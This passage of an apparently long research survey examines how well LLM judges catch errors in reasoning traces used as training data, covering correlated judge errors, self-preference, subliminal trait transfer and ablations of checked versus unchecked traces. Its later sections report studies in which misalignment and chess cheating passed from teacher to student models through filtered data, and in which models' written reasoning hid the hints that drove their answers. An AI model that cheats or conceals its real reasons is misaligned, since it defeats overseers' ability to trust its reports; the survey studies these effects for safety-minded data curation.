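| Judge | One step: errors caught | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: error reported | Whole chain: exact step named | Whole chain: false alarms |
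|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

On whole chains, the judges reported an error in about nine out of ten altered solutions, but also in roughly half of the sound ones. Their high detection rate therefore partly reflects a tendency to report errors whether or not there is one. When they reported an error, they named a step within two places of the right one 76–81% of the time. On average, their guesses were 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first thing that looks suspicious.

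GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the errors here, against 14% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the problems in Hard2Verify are much harder and its wrong steps include ones that merely inherit an earlier mistake. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to use results on planted errors to predict how well a judge will catch frontier models' mistakes.

Mittal and Arike recommend o4-mini, partly because it has the largest gap between errors caught and false alarms. For a search that can keep generating new proposals, the ratio of correct steps accepted to incorrect steps accepted is more useful. This ratio is about 13 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 11 for o4-mini and 5 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek might therefore produce chains with slightly fewer errors, but it rejects nearly three in ten correct steps. Its lead over o4-mini in catching errors was too small to be statistically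 reliable.

In the one-step test, o4-mini caught 93.1% of changed numbers and 94.9% of changed operators, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It caught only 81.1% of moderate rewrites, though there were just 37 of these. The errors it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols and more ordinary prose, which leaves less to check against the earlier steps.

All three judges caught the same 79.8% of errors. Mittal and Arike estimate that rejecting a step whenever any judge objected could raise detection above 98%. But this would also combine the judges' false alarms, giving a rate of at least 29.6%, which is DeepSeek's rate alone.

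### Missing steps

A reasoning chain can be incomplete without containing a false statement. For example, "3 × 12 = 36 rolls, so 24 rolls are left" gives the right answer to the baker's problem but omits the sale and the second batch.

Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, and the judges rated the completeness of the shortened solutions from 0 to 4. To provide reference scores, GPT-4.1 rated the same shortened solutions with access to the full originals and a list of the deleted steps.

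| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The highest level of deletion removes six steps from a 13-step solution, and the judges still rated chains at that level about 3 out of 4. They were also poor at ranking the chains. At each level of deletion, their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the reference, and DeepSeek's correlation was about zero at the lowest level. The size of the overrating is uncertain because the reference comes from a model rather than people, but GPT-4.1 rated the same chains much lower when it was shown what was missing.

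Judges also had trouble with omissions in other tests. *MedPRMBench* (2026) covers 14 types of error in medical reasoning, and its own trained step scorer was weakest on missed prerequisites and safety checks. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a sound explanation and one with a planted flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall on a set of 139 difficult pairs, with 76.3% correct. On the 30 pairs where the flaw was an omission, it preferred the complete answer only 36.7% of the time, though with so few pairs its true accuracy may be no worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the weaker judges overall, did best on omissions, with 56.7% correct.

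Missing steps are a particular problem in training data because a student model trained on such chains may learn to skip the same steps. Comparing chain lengths won't reliably reveal them, since a short chain may be complete and a long one may repeat itself.

### Flawed reasoning with a correct answer

In a pipeline that checks outcomes, the errors that matter most are those that leave the final answer correct. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* includes a test of judges on such errors, M-JudgeBench, for questions with pictures. The flawed solutions were made by taking solutions to fairly easy questions and adding a misreading of the picture, a logical fallacy or a small slip such as a miscopied symbol, without changing the answer. The judge sees the clean and flawed solutions side by side and picks the better one.

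| Judge | Misread picture | Fallacy | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 93.2% | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |

Large judges did very well on misreadings and fallacies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored close to chance, which is a concern for groups of judges like Mulberry's, where its predecessor of the same size had one of the four votes.

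The task is much easier when the judge sees both the correct and the flawed version, because it only has to find where they differ and decide which is right. A judge that rates one step at a time has no correct version to compare it with. A tree search could provide a similar comparison by showing the judge several candidate steps together, but all of them might be wrong.

The benchmark also contains natural pairs, in which one model answered a question once correctly and once incorrectly. On natural pairs of short solutions, GPT-5 picked the correct one only 56.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.6%. The planted errors were in easier questions, which partly explains why the judges did better on them.

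A newer test without a clean copy also gave weaker results. In *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026), GPT-6 Astra accepted 89.0% of true items about 3D content and rejected 61.0% of false ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash was more even, accepting 72.6% of true items and rejecting 73.4% of false ones. A judge needs much the same ability to notice that a reasoning step misdescribes a picture, though this test didn't use reasoning traces.

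### Rollouts as a judge

Rollout scoring also judges steps, but it does not penalize errors that the generator goes on to repair, and strong reasoning models repair many. Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps and invented facts into the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that all of them had already solved, and then sampled eight continuations from each altered trace. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer by majority almost every time. Rollout scoring with these models would therefore give many of the inserted errors nearly full marks. Rollouts from a better generator are weaker evidence of whether the last step was valid.

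Rollouts are also a noisy way to find the step where a chain went wrong. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance of success before and after each step, with 16 rollouts at each point. The change was statistically distinguishable from zero for only 24.0% of steps with Qwen3-14B, 18.7% with gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% with a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the remaining steps may have changed nothing, but 16 rollouts can't separate those from steps that moderately lowered the chance of success.

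The arithmetic is unfavourable because each change is a difference between two noisy estimates. Suppose the chance of success is near one half and a step lowers it by 0.05. To detect this 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, the number of rollouts needed at each point is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570.$$

With 16 rollouts, the score has to change by about 0.35 before the change can be distinguished from sampling noise. Mentor-Intern Collaborative Search uses six interns, so its score is even coarser.

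A large decline over several steps is easier to detect than a small drop at one step. In one of Qwen3-14B's traces, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.89 to 0.19, yet no single step showed a statistically clear drop. Xiong and colleagues therefore compared each prefix with the start of the trace. They labelled as bad the first step at which the chance of success was clearly below a set fraction of its initial value, and left out uncertain steps and all later ones. A small add-on to Qwen3-14B, trained with these labels and then on final answers, learned to reject steps the model had written and raised its average on five sets of contest problems from 54.5% to 64.6%. When they also labelled the later steps as bad, the average was only 57.1%, probably because an earlier step had caused the problem.

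The noise and the tolerance for repairable errors carry over to models trained on rollout labels. Math-Shepherd's labels correlated well with human ones, but its 7-billion-parameter scorer found the first error in 14–32% of wrong traces on ProcessBench. A model of similar size trained on PRM800K's human labels found it in 30–53%. The two start from different base models, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Its scorer trained on rollout labels averaged an *F* of 27.7% on ProcessBench, and labels based on an information measure gave better results on all the problem sets.

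### Checking steps with a logic solver

A formal solver could remove some of this uncertainty if the step can be translated into logic. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the translation. The method divides a step into the facts it uses, any background knowledge it assumes and its conclusion. The solver then checks whether the conclusion could be false while the facts and assumptions hold. If it could not, the conclusion follows.

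In the baker example, the facts would be 3 trays and 12 rolls per tray, and the assumption would be that the total is their product. A total of 38 contradicts these, so the solver would refute "3 × 12 = 38".

The solver can't check whether the facts and assumptions are true. LogicTrack therefore checks separately, partly with a language model, that the facts come from the question and that the background knowledge is acceptable. It also checks that the premises don't contradict one another, since any conclusion can be derived from contradictory premises. If a step scores too low, the generator gets a description of the failure and tries again.

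Hu and colleagues tested this on eight sets of reasoning problems in ordinary language. On tax law questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that the solver could not verify fell from 32.6% to 10.8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 60.3% to 73.2%. With Gemini 2.5 on a set of logic problems, the unverified share rose from 63.8% to 74.0%. An unverified step isn't necessarily wrong, because the translation may have failed or the solver may have reached no verdict. A verified step can also be wrong if the translation changed its meaning. So these figures don't measure how many errors the solver caught.

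On the tax questions, checking the premises alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points, almost as much as the 12.9 points from the solver alone. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on judgements that a solver can't make. Hu and colleagues also turned about 6,000 of the searches into training traces that include the rejected steps and mark where the model should go back. After training on these traces, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.1% of questions correctly on average, compared with 56.8% when it used the live solver without the training.

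A false premise followed by valid reasoning remains hard to test for. *RPCBench* (2026) offers indirect evidence from requests for recommendations that contain a faulty assumption. GPT-5.5 pointed out the assumption in 59.6% of these requests, and other recent large models had similar rates. A judge explicitly told to check every premise might do better.

### How well judges catch each type of error

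The results below come from different judges and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Error type | How well judges catch it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Usually well. o4-mini caught 93% of planted number changes and 95% of operator changes. | Mittal and Arike |
| Contradiction of earlier steps | Usually well in ordinary mathematics. Three judges caught 83–95% of planted inconsistencies, with false alarms on 10–30% of correct steps. | Mittal and Arike |
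| Unsupported inference | Very unevenly. In olympiad-level solutions, GPT-5 caught about 79% of wrong steps, including unsupported ones, and GPT-4.1 about 14%. | Pandit and colleagues |
| Missing step | Poorly. Judges gave about 3 out of 4 for completeness with 70% of the middle steps gone, and the best judge overall caught 37% of difficult omissions. | Mittal and Arike; Li and colleagues |
| Misread image | Very well next to a clean version (97% for GPT-5). Less well without one, since GPT-6 Astra rejected 61% of false items about 3D content. | M-JudgeBench; *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* |
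| Wrong premise with valid reasoning | Uncertain, with only indirect evidence. GPT-5.5 pointed out 60% of faulty assumptions in requests for recommendations. | *RPCBench* |

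## Errors the judge shares with the generators, and traits it cannot see

A judge that catches most errors in a benchmark may catch far fewer in a search, because the generators may make the same mistakes as the judge. If they all rate a wrong step as plausible, it stays in the trace, and adding similar generators or judges does little to prevent this. Even a judge that shared none of the generators' errors could assess only what each step states. A student model may learn things from the text that no step states, and the stated steps may not reflect how the generator actually reached its answer.

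### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

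On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option 33% of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% expected by chance. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are especially plausible, but that doesn't make a judge that picks them any more useful.

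On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed about 7 points more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

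Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA. It compares the agreement between two models with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give each option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one answer. If they were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 52%. If they agree on 76% of questions, κ*ₚ* is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, halfway between the scores for independent models (0) and identical ones (1).

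Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate models tended to be more similar to other developers' models. Choosing the strongest available models for every role may therefore mean choosing models with similar weaknesses.

### Judging similar models

Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by using its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

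Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

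In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured false acceptances directly, with judges checking whole solutions on nine sets of problems. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong solutions it accepted. Judges helped most when they checked models from other families and least when they checked themselves. Reasoning training widened this gap in the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues examined. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model finds less. Qwen3 checked its work in 96% of its outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

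### Judges and their own text

A judge may also favour text because the judge itself wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. The paper looked only at outputs that failed a criterion, and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

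On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, eight of twelve judges clearly favoured themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass a failure of its own, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so both error rates behind its ratio are probably fairly small. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two judges showed a clear effect.

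These ratios don't separate favouritism from shared errors. A model that missed an error while writing may miss it again while judging, even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own. Either way, the effect on the search data is the same. Suppose 70% of proposed steps are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right steps, 30% of other models' wrong steps and 45% of its own wrong steps. By the accepted-step formula, 87.5% of the steps it accepts from other models are right, compared with about 82% of the steps it accepts from itself.

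Other studies suggest that the preference varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to outputs from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no reliable preference in any of the three families it tested. Surface features such as length can also mislead judges, whoever wrote the text.

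### Three jurors

Suppose three jurors each accept 90% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones, and 70% of proposed steps are correct. The table compares jurors whose errors are independent, jurors who always agree, and an intermediate case in which the jurors share one verdict on 40% of steps and decide independently on the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

| Jurors' errors | Rule for accepting a step | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps accepted | Accepted steps that are right | Eight-step chains right throughout |
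|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Two of three | 22% | 97% | 91% | 48% |
| Independent | All three | 3% | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Partly shared | Two of three | 25% | 94% | 90% | 42% |
| Partly shared | All three | 14% | 80% | 93% | 57% |
| Fully shared | Either | 30% | 90% | 87.5% | 34% |

If jurors share all their errors, three are no better than one and cost three times as much to run. Partly shared errors do the most harm under the strict rule, which requires a unanimous verdict. It then accepts 14% of wrong steps, up from 3% when errors are independent. Assuming independence is therefore riskiest for developers who rely on unanimous verdicts.

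A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Three jurors with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.7 votes. However many jurors join, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5.

Real panels come close to this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task resembles checking whether a step follows from the previous ones. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli estimates for nine independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,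 compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The answer key was a majority vote of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Stronger judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open models were less accurate but together were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

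### How much other families and programs help

The usual remedy is to take judges from other model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, and their errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. By the formula above, choosing three judges from different families instead of the same one would modestly increase their worth, from 1.5 independent votes to 1.8.

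Choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between frontier and small open judges, it was only 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but did not always improve accuracy. In one test, the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In a second test, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Weak judges may make different mistakes simply because they make so many.

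Mixed panels also reduce self-preference. In the IFEval test by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among judges from five model families reduced it but did not eliminate it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. CoMCTS has some variety because its four generators also rate the steps, but two of them belong to the Qwen2-VL family.

A program that runs a test gives the same verdict whichever model wrote the code, so self-preference disappears for anything the test covers. Shared errors can still occur if a language model writes the test or translates the step into a form the program can check. If the translator misreads the question in the same way as the generator, the program will accept the misreading.

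### Similar students

Students also tend to gain less from models whose errors resemble their own. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialized in the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. The correlation between a student's gain and how similar its errors had been to the smaller model's was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. These students learned from single answers, so the size of the effect may differ for reasoning traces.

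A teacher that resembles the student has a further drawback, because its unintended traits pass to the student more easily.

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but did not receive the instruction. After fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Neither people nor language models could find signs of the preference in the numbers.

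Cloud and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reasoning traces. Earlier training had made the teacher misaligned, meaning inclined to give harmful answers. It wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school math problems, and the researchers removed those that had wrong answers or that a judge model flagged as suspect. The student trained on the remaining traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recounts that the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

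*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends an experiment with small image networks that suggests why the base model matters. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits and has three extra outputs that don't count towards its training loss. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. The student can then classify digits, although its training included none. When the two networks start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost any input can push its weights towards the teacher's.

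Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested filtered traces on five open models. Teachers with a favourite animal solved problems from GSM8K, and the filter removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Averaged over training checkpoints, the probability that the student named that animal first was 3.3 points above its starting value, while for students of neutral teachers it was 0.2 points below. Most of the increase came from Gemma-3-4B, which rose by 13.3 points, while the other four models rose by 0.3 to 1.1. The same traces raised math accuracy by 23 points, so a developer who measured only math would have considered the training successful.

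Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the average rise to 0.9 points by penalizing the student for departing from its original predictions early in training. The penalty lowered the gain in math by less than one point.

Whether a student picks up its teacher's trait also depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% when they trained only a very small add-on, a method known as LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the whole effect to LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights also produced the preference with enough data, up to a million lists in one case. A large set of traces may therefore pass on a trait that a small pilot set does not.

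Skills and behaviors can pass this way too, not only preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when they restricted training in both models to certain layers. In another test, they trained a student on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess. The student attempted to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before training. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than a written trace.

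### Transfer between different models

Follow-ups from 2026 show that traits can transfer without a shared base model, but much more weakly. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for a control. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats, and the student named the cat in a few percent of answers. A Qwen student trained on the same lists did so in 57–80%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

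*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, and unrelated text seems to carry mainly the parts of that direction specific to one model.

Ordinary prose can carry a trait between model families more easily, partly because the filter misses some text whose meaning reflects the trait. Feng and colleagues re-examined a set of answers from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. A judge had removed every answer in which it noticed a sign of the preference, but about one in two hundred of the remaining answers contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". In a sample of answers with such words, a newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half. After it filtered a fresh set of answers, students named Catholicism about half as often. A better judge can therefore remove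 part of the signal from prose, but a number list may contain nothing it can detect.

For traces pooled from several models, the greatest risk probably comes from a generator that shares the student's base model. If Qwen2-VL-7B were the student in a CoMCTS pipeline, one of the four generators would share its base. Pooling should dilute that generator's traits. When Feng and colleagues mixed a biased teacher's answers with clean ones, the transfer weakened, and it disappeared when the biased answers were a small share of the mix. But pooling would not dilute a trait that all the generators share. Choosing a student with a different base from every generator would be a simple precaution, though none of these experiments tested it on chains that several models wrote together.

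### Traits in the judge's choices

A judge can influence the student without writing any of the text. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, a model with a hidden preference selects pairs of responses from an existing dataset, and a student trained on those pairs can acquire the preference.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect with scores. Their students wrote invented syllables or numbers and trained on a judge's scores for them. The judge was the student's base model, with a preference for one animal. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the student's preference moved detectably towards that animal. The shifts were small, and the animals students named in their answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi did not detect the effect when the judge came from another model family, which is a further reason to choose a judge from outside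 the student's family.

Pruning also determines which questions stay in the data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39–84% of biased teachers' outputs and almost none of neutral teachers' outputs. Which questions survive might therefore carry information about the trait that checking each trace separately would not reveal. This can't fully explain the transfer, because traits also passed to the student in larger models where the filter kept most of the data.

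### Steps that were not the reasons

A generator might take the answer to the baker's problem, 24, from memorized training data and then write three correct steps that lead to it. The judge would rightly accept every step, even though the model did not use those steps to get its answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of gap by giving models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer in the prompt. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

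Some trace pipelines create the same gap by design. STaR's hinted traces and the mentors' traces in Mentor-Intern Collaborative Search come from models that already had the correct answer.

The traces can still be good teaching material despite this, since a valid derivation is valid however the model found it. But it does harm when a trace claims an observation the model never made, as can happen in the mentors' medical traces. It also matters if developers later read the student's traces to find out why it gave an answer, because the student may have learned to write justifications that leave out the real cause.

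A judge can't detect the gap from the text alone. Developers can look for it by changing the input, such as by removing a hint or altering a step, and checking whether the answer changes. When von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps, strong models usually reached the right answer anyway. This suggests the answer did not depend on the altered step, though the model may have noticed the error and corrected it.

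## Training runs that compare checked with unchecked traces

A judge's mistakes matter only if they change what the student learns, which training runs can test directly. A fair test would train two copies of a student on the same questions, with equal numbers of traces from the same generators, and vary only whether the traces are checked. Published comparisons usually change something else too, such as the model that writes the traces, so how much we can learn about the judge from each study depends on its control.

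### Students compared with untrained models

Huang and colleagues trained four student models on traces for about 260,000 questions. The traces came from CoMCTS, the search in which four models write and rate the steps together. The table shows each student's average over eight benchmarks, which cover subjects including mathematics, charts and general questions about images.

| Student | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
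|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 39.7 | 50.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 42.5 | 47.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.8 | 53.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.7 | 58.9 | 4.2 |

The control is the same model without the training, so the gains include any benefit the student would also have got from unchecked solutions by GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B. LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen2-VL-2B were not part of the search and still improved, so a student can benefit from the traces without having helped generate them.

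More than half of Qwen2-VL-7B's average gain comes from one benchmark, MM-Math, where its score rose from 5.9% to 23.7%. On the other seven benchmarks it gained an average of about 2.3 points. The four untrained models scored between 0.6% and 5.9% on MM-Math, so low that they may not have been writing out full solutions. Training on unchecked traces might have fixed that problem just as well.

Huang and colleagues also compare their students with models that other teams had trained on reasoning data. Their student built on LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 56.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, against 50.6% for LLaVA-Reasoner and 49.8% for Insight-V. But LLaVA-Reasoner did better on charts (83.0% against 79.5%), and Insight-V did better on MMStar, a general test (57.4% against 54.5%). The training sets come from different pipelines, so these scores are weak evidence about the search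 or its judge.

Adding the 15,000 reflection traces, each with a wrong step and its correction, raised MathVista accuracy from 50.9% to 51.7%, a small gain on one test. The 51.7% matches the 2-billion-parameter student's score, so the comparison probably used that model.

A better control would be a student trained on correct solutions that GPT-4o wrote without any search, which would show what the search and the ratings add. Another option would be to train students on the output of different searches. Huang and colleagues compared CoMCTS with ReST-MCTS\*, the 2024 method that scores partial solutions, but they compared only the searches, not students trained on the output. ReST-MCTS\* found a correct chain for 65.6% of their geometry questions, and CoMCTS found one for 80.2%.

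### Traces from a different teacher

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin and colleagues compared two sets of reasoning traces. They made the first with a tree search in which one general-purpose model writes the thinking steps, another writes the reflections, and fixed rules check the answer. The second, Sky-T1, contains traces from QwQ, a reasoning model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned four small student models on each set but don't state how many traces either set contained. The table shows accuracy on MATH and on following instructions in English.

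| Student | MATH: untrained / Sky-T1 / tree search | Instructions: untrained / Sky-T1 / tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% / 44.0% / 51.4% | 76.2% / 31.6% / 76.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.0% / 19.0% / 38.6% | 47.8% / 10.0% / 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% / 61.6% / 64.0% | 72.8% / 24.5% / 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.4% / 34.4% / 46.8% | 43.8% / 11.8% / 51.6% |

Models trained on the tree-search traces outscored those trained on Sky-T1 traces in every comparison in the table, often by a wide margin. But the Sky-T1 models did worse than models trained on neither, so the margin is mostly due to harm from the Sky-T1 traces. Yin and colleagues attribute this harm to small models copying the style of long reasoning without its substance. These models repeat themselves or keep reconsidering, and never give an answer.

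The result is useful to anyone who trains small models, but it isn't evidence that a judge helps. Marco-o1 v2 has no step scores, and the two sets of traces differ in source and reasoning style. The tree-search traces raised MATH scores by 2.0 to 8.4 points over the untrained models, and again the students were learning from much larger models.

A second experiment shows that the length of the chains, which a check for errors ignores, can strongly affect how often the student gives a usable answer. Yin and colleagues used chains from their search for direct preference optimization, which trains the student to favour a correct chain over a wrong one. They varied only the length of the chains, and every preferred chain had passed the same outcome check. With long chains, the student gave no usable answer to 32.3% of Chinese instruction tasks and 28.4% of MATH problems. With short ones, these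 shares fell to 1.9% and 16.2%, but on AIME, a set of 60 contest problems, the share rose from 52% to 60%.

Preference training also hurt the Llama-3.1-8B student badly at first. Its MATH accuracy fell from 51.4% to 41.8% and its English instruction score from 76.6% to 6.3%, because it mostly stopped giving answers. Yin and colleagues fixed this by balancing the lengths, softening the preference labels, adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and ignoring the tokens that the two chains share. The student then reached 51.0% on MATH and between 72.0% and 79.1% on the instruction tests, close to its scores after fine-tuning alone, so using the tree's wrong chains this way brought no gain in mathematics.

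### Searched and unsearched traces from the same mentors

Of these studies, the ablation by Sun and colleagues for the medical model Chiron-o1 comes closest to a direct test. In their search, several large models (mentors) propose steps, and the search keeps the step from which small models (interns) most often reach the correct answer. In the control, a mentor wrote the whole trace and interns did not score it. They trained InternVL3-8B on the traces, which covered up to 8,328 questions about clinical cases.

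Most runs also included existing sets of medical questions about images ("image questions" in the table). Quality control is the later filter based on how the interns' scores change from round to round.

| Traces | Quality control | Image questions | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | MMMU (health) | MedXpertQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes | 73.6 | 80.3 | 49.7 | 23.2 | 56.7 |
| Unsearched | – | Yes | 75.7 | 81.2 | 51.6 | 23.6 | 58.0 |
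| Searched | No | Yes | 74.3 | 82.6 | 49.3 | 22.6 | 57.2 |
| Searched | Yes | Yes | 76.8 | 83.2 | 54.6 | 24.2 | 59.7 |
| Unsearched | – | No | 71.3 | 76.9 | 52.3 | 23.4 | 56.0 |
| Searched | Yes | No | 72.4 | 75.0 | 51.1 | 24.0 | 55.6 |

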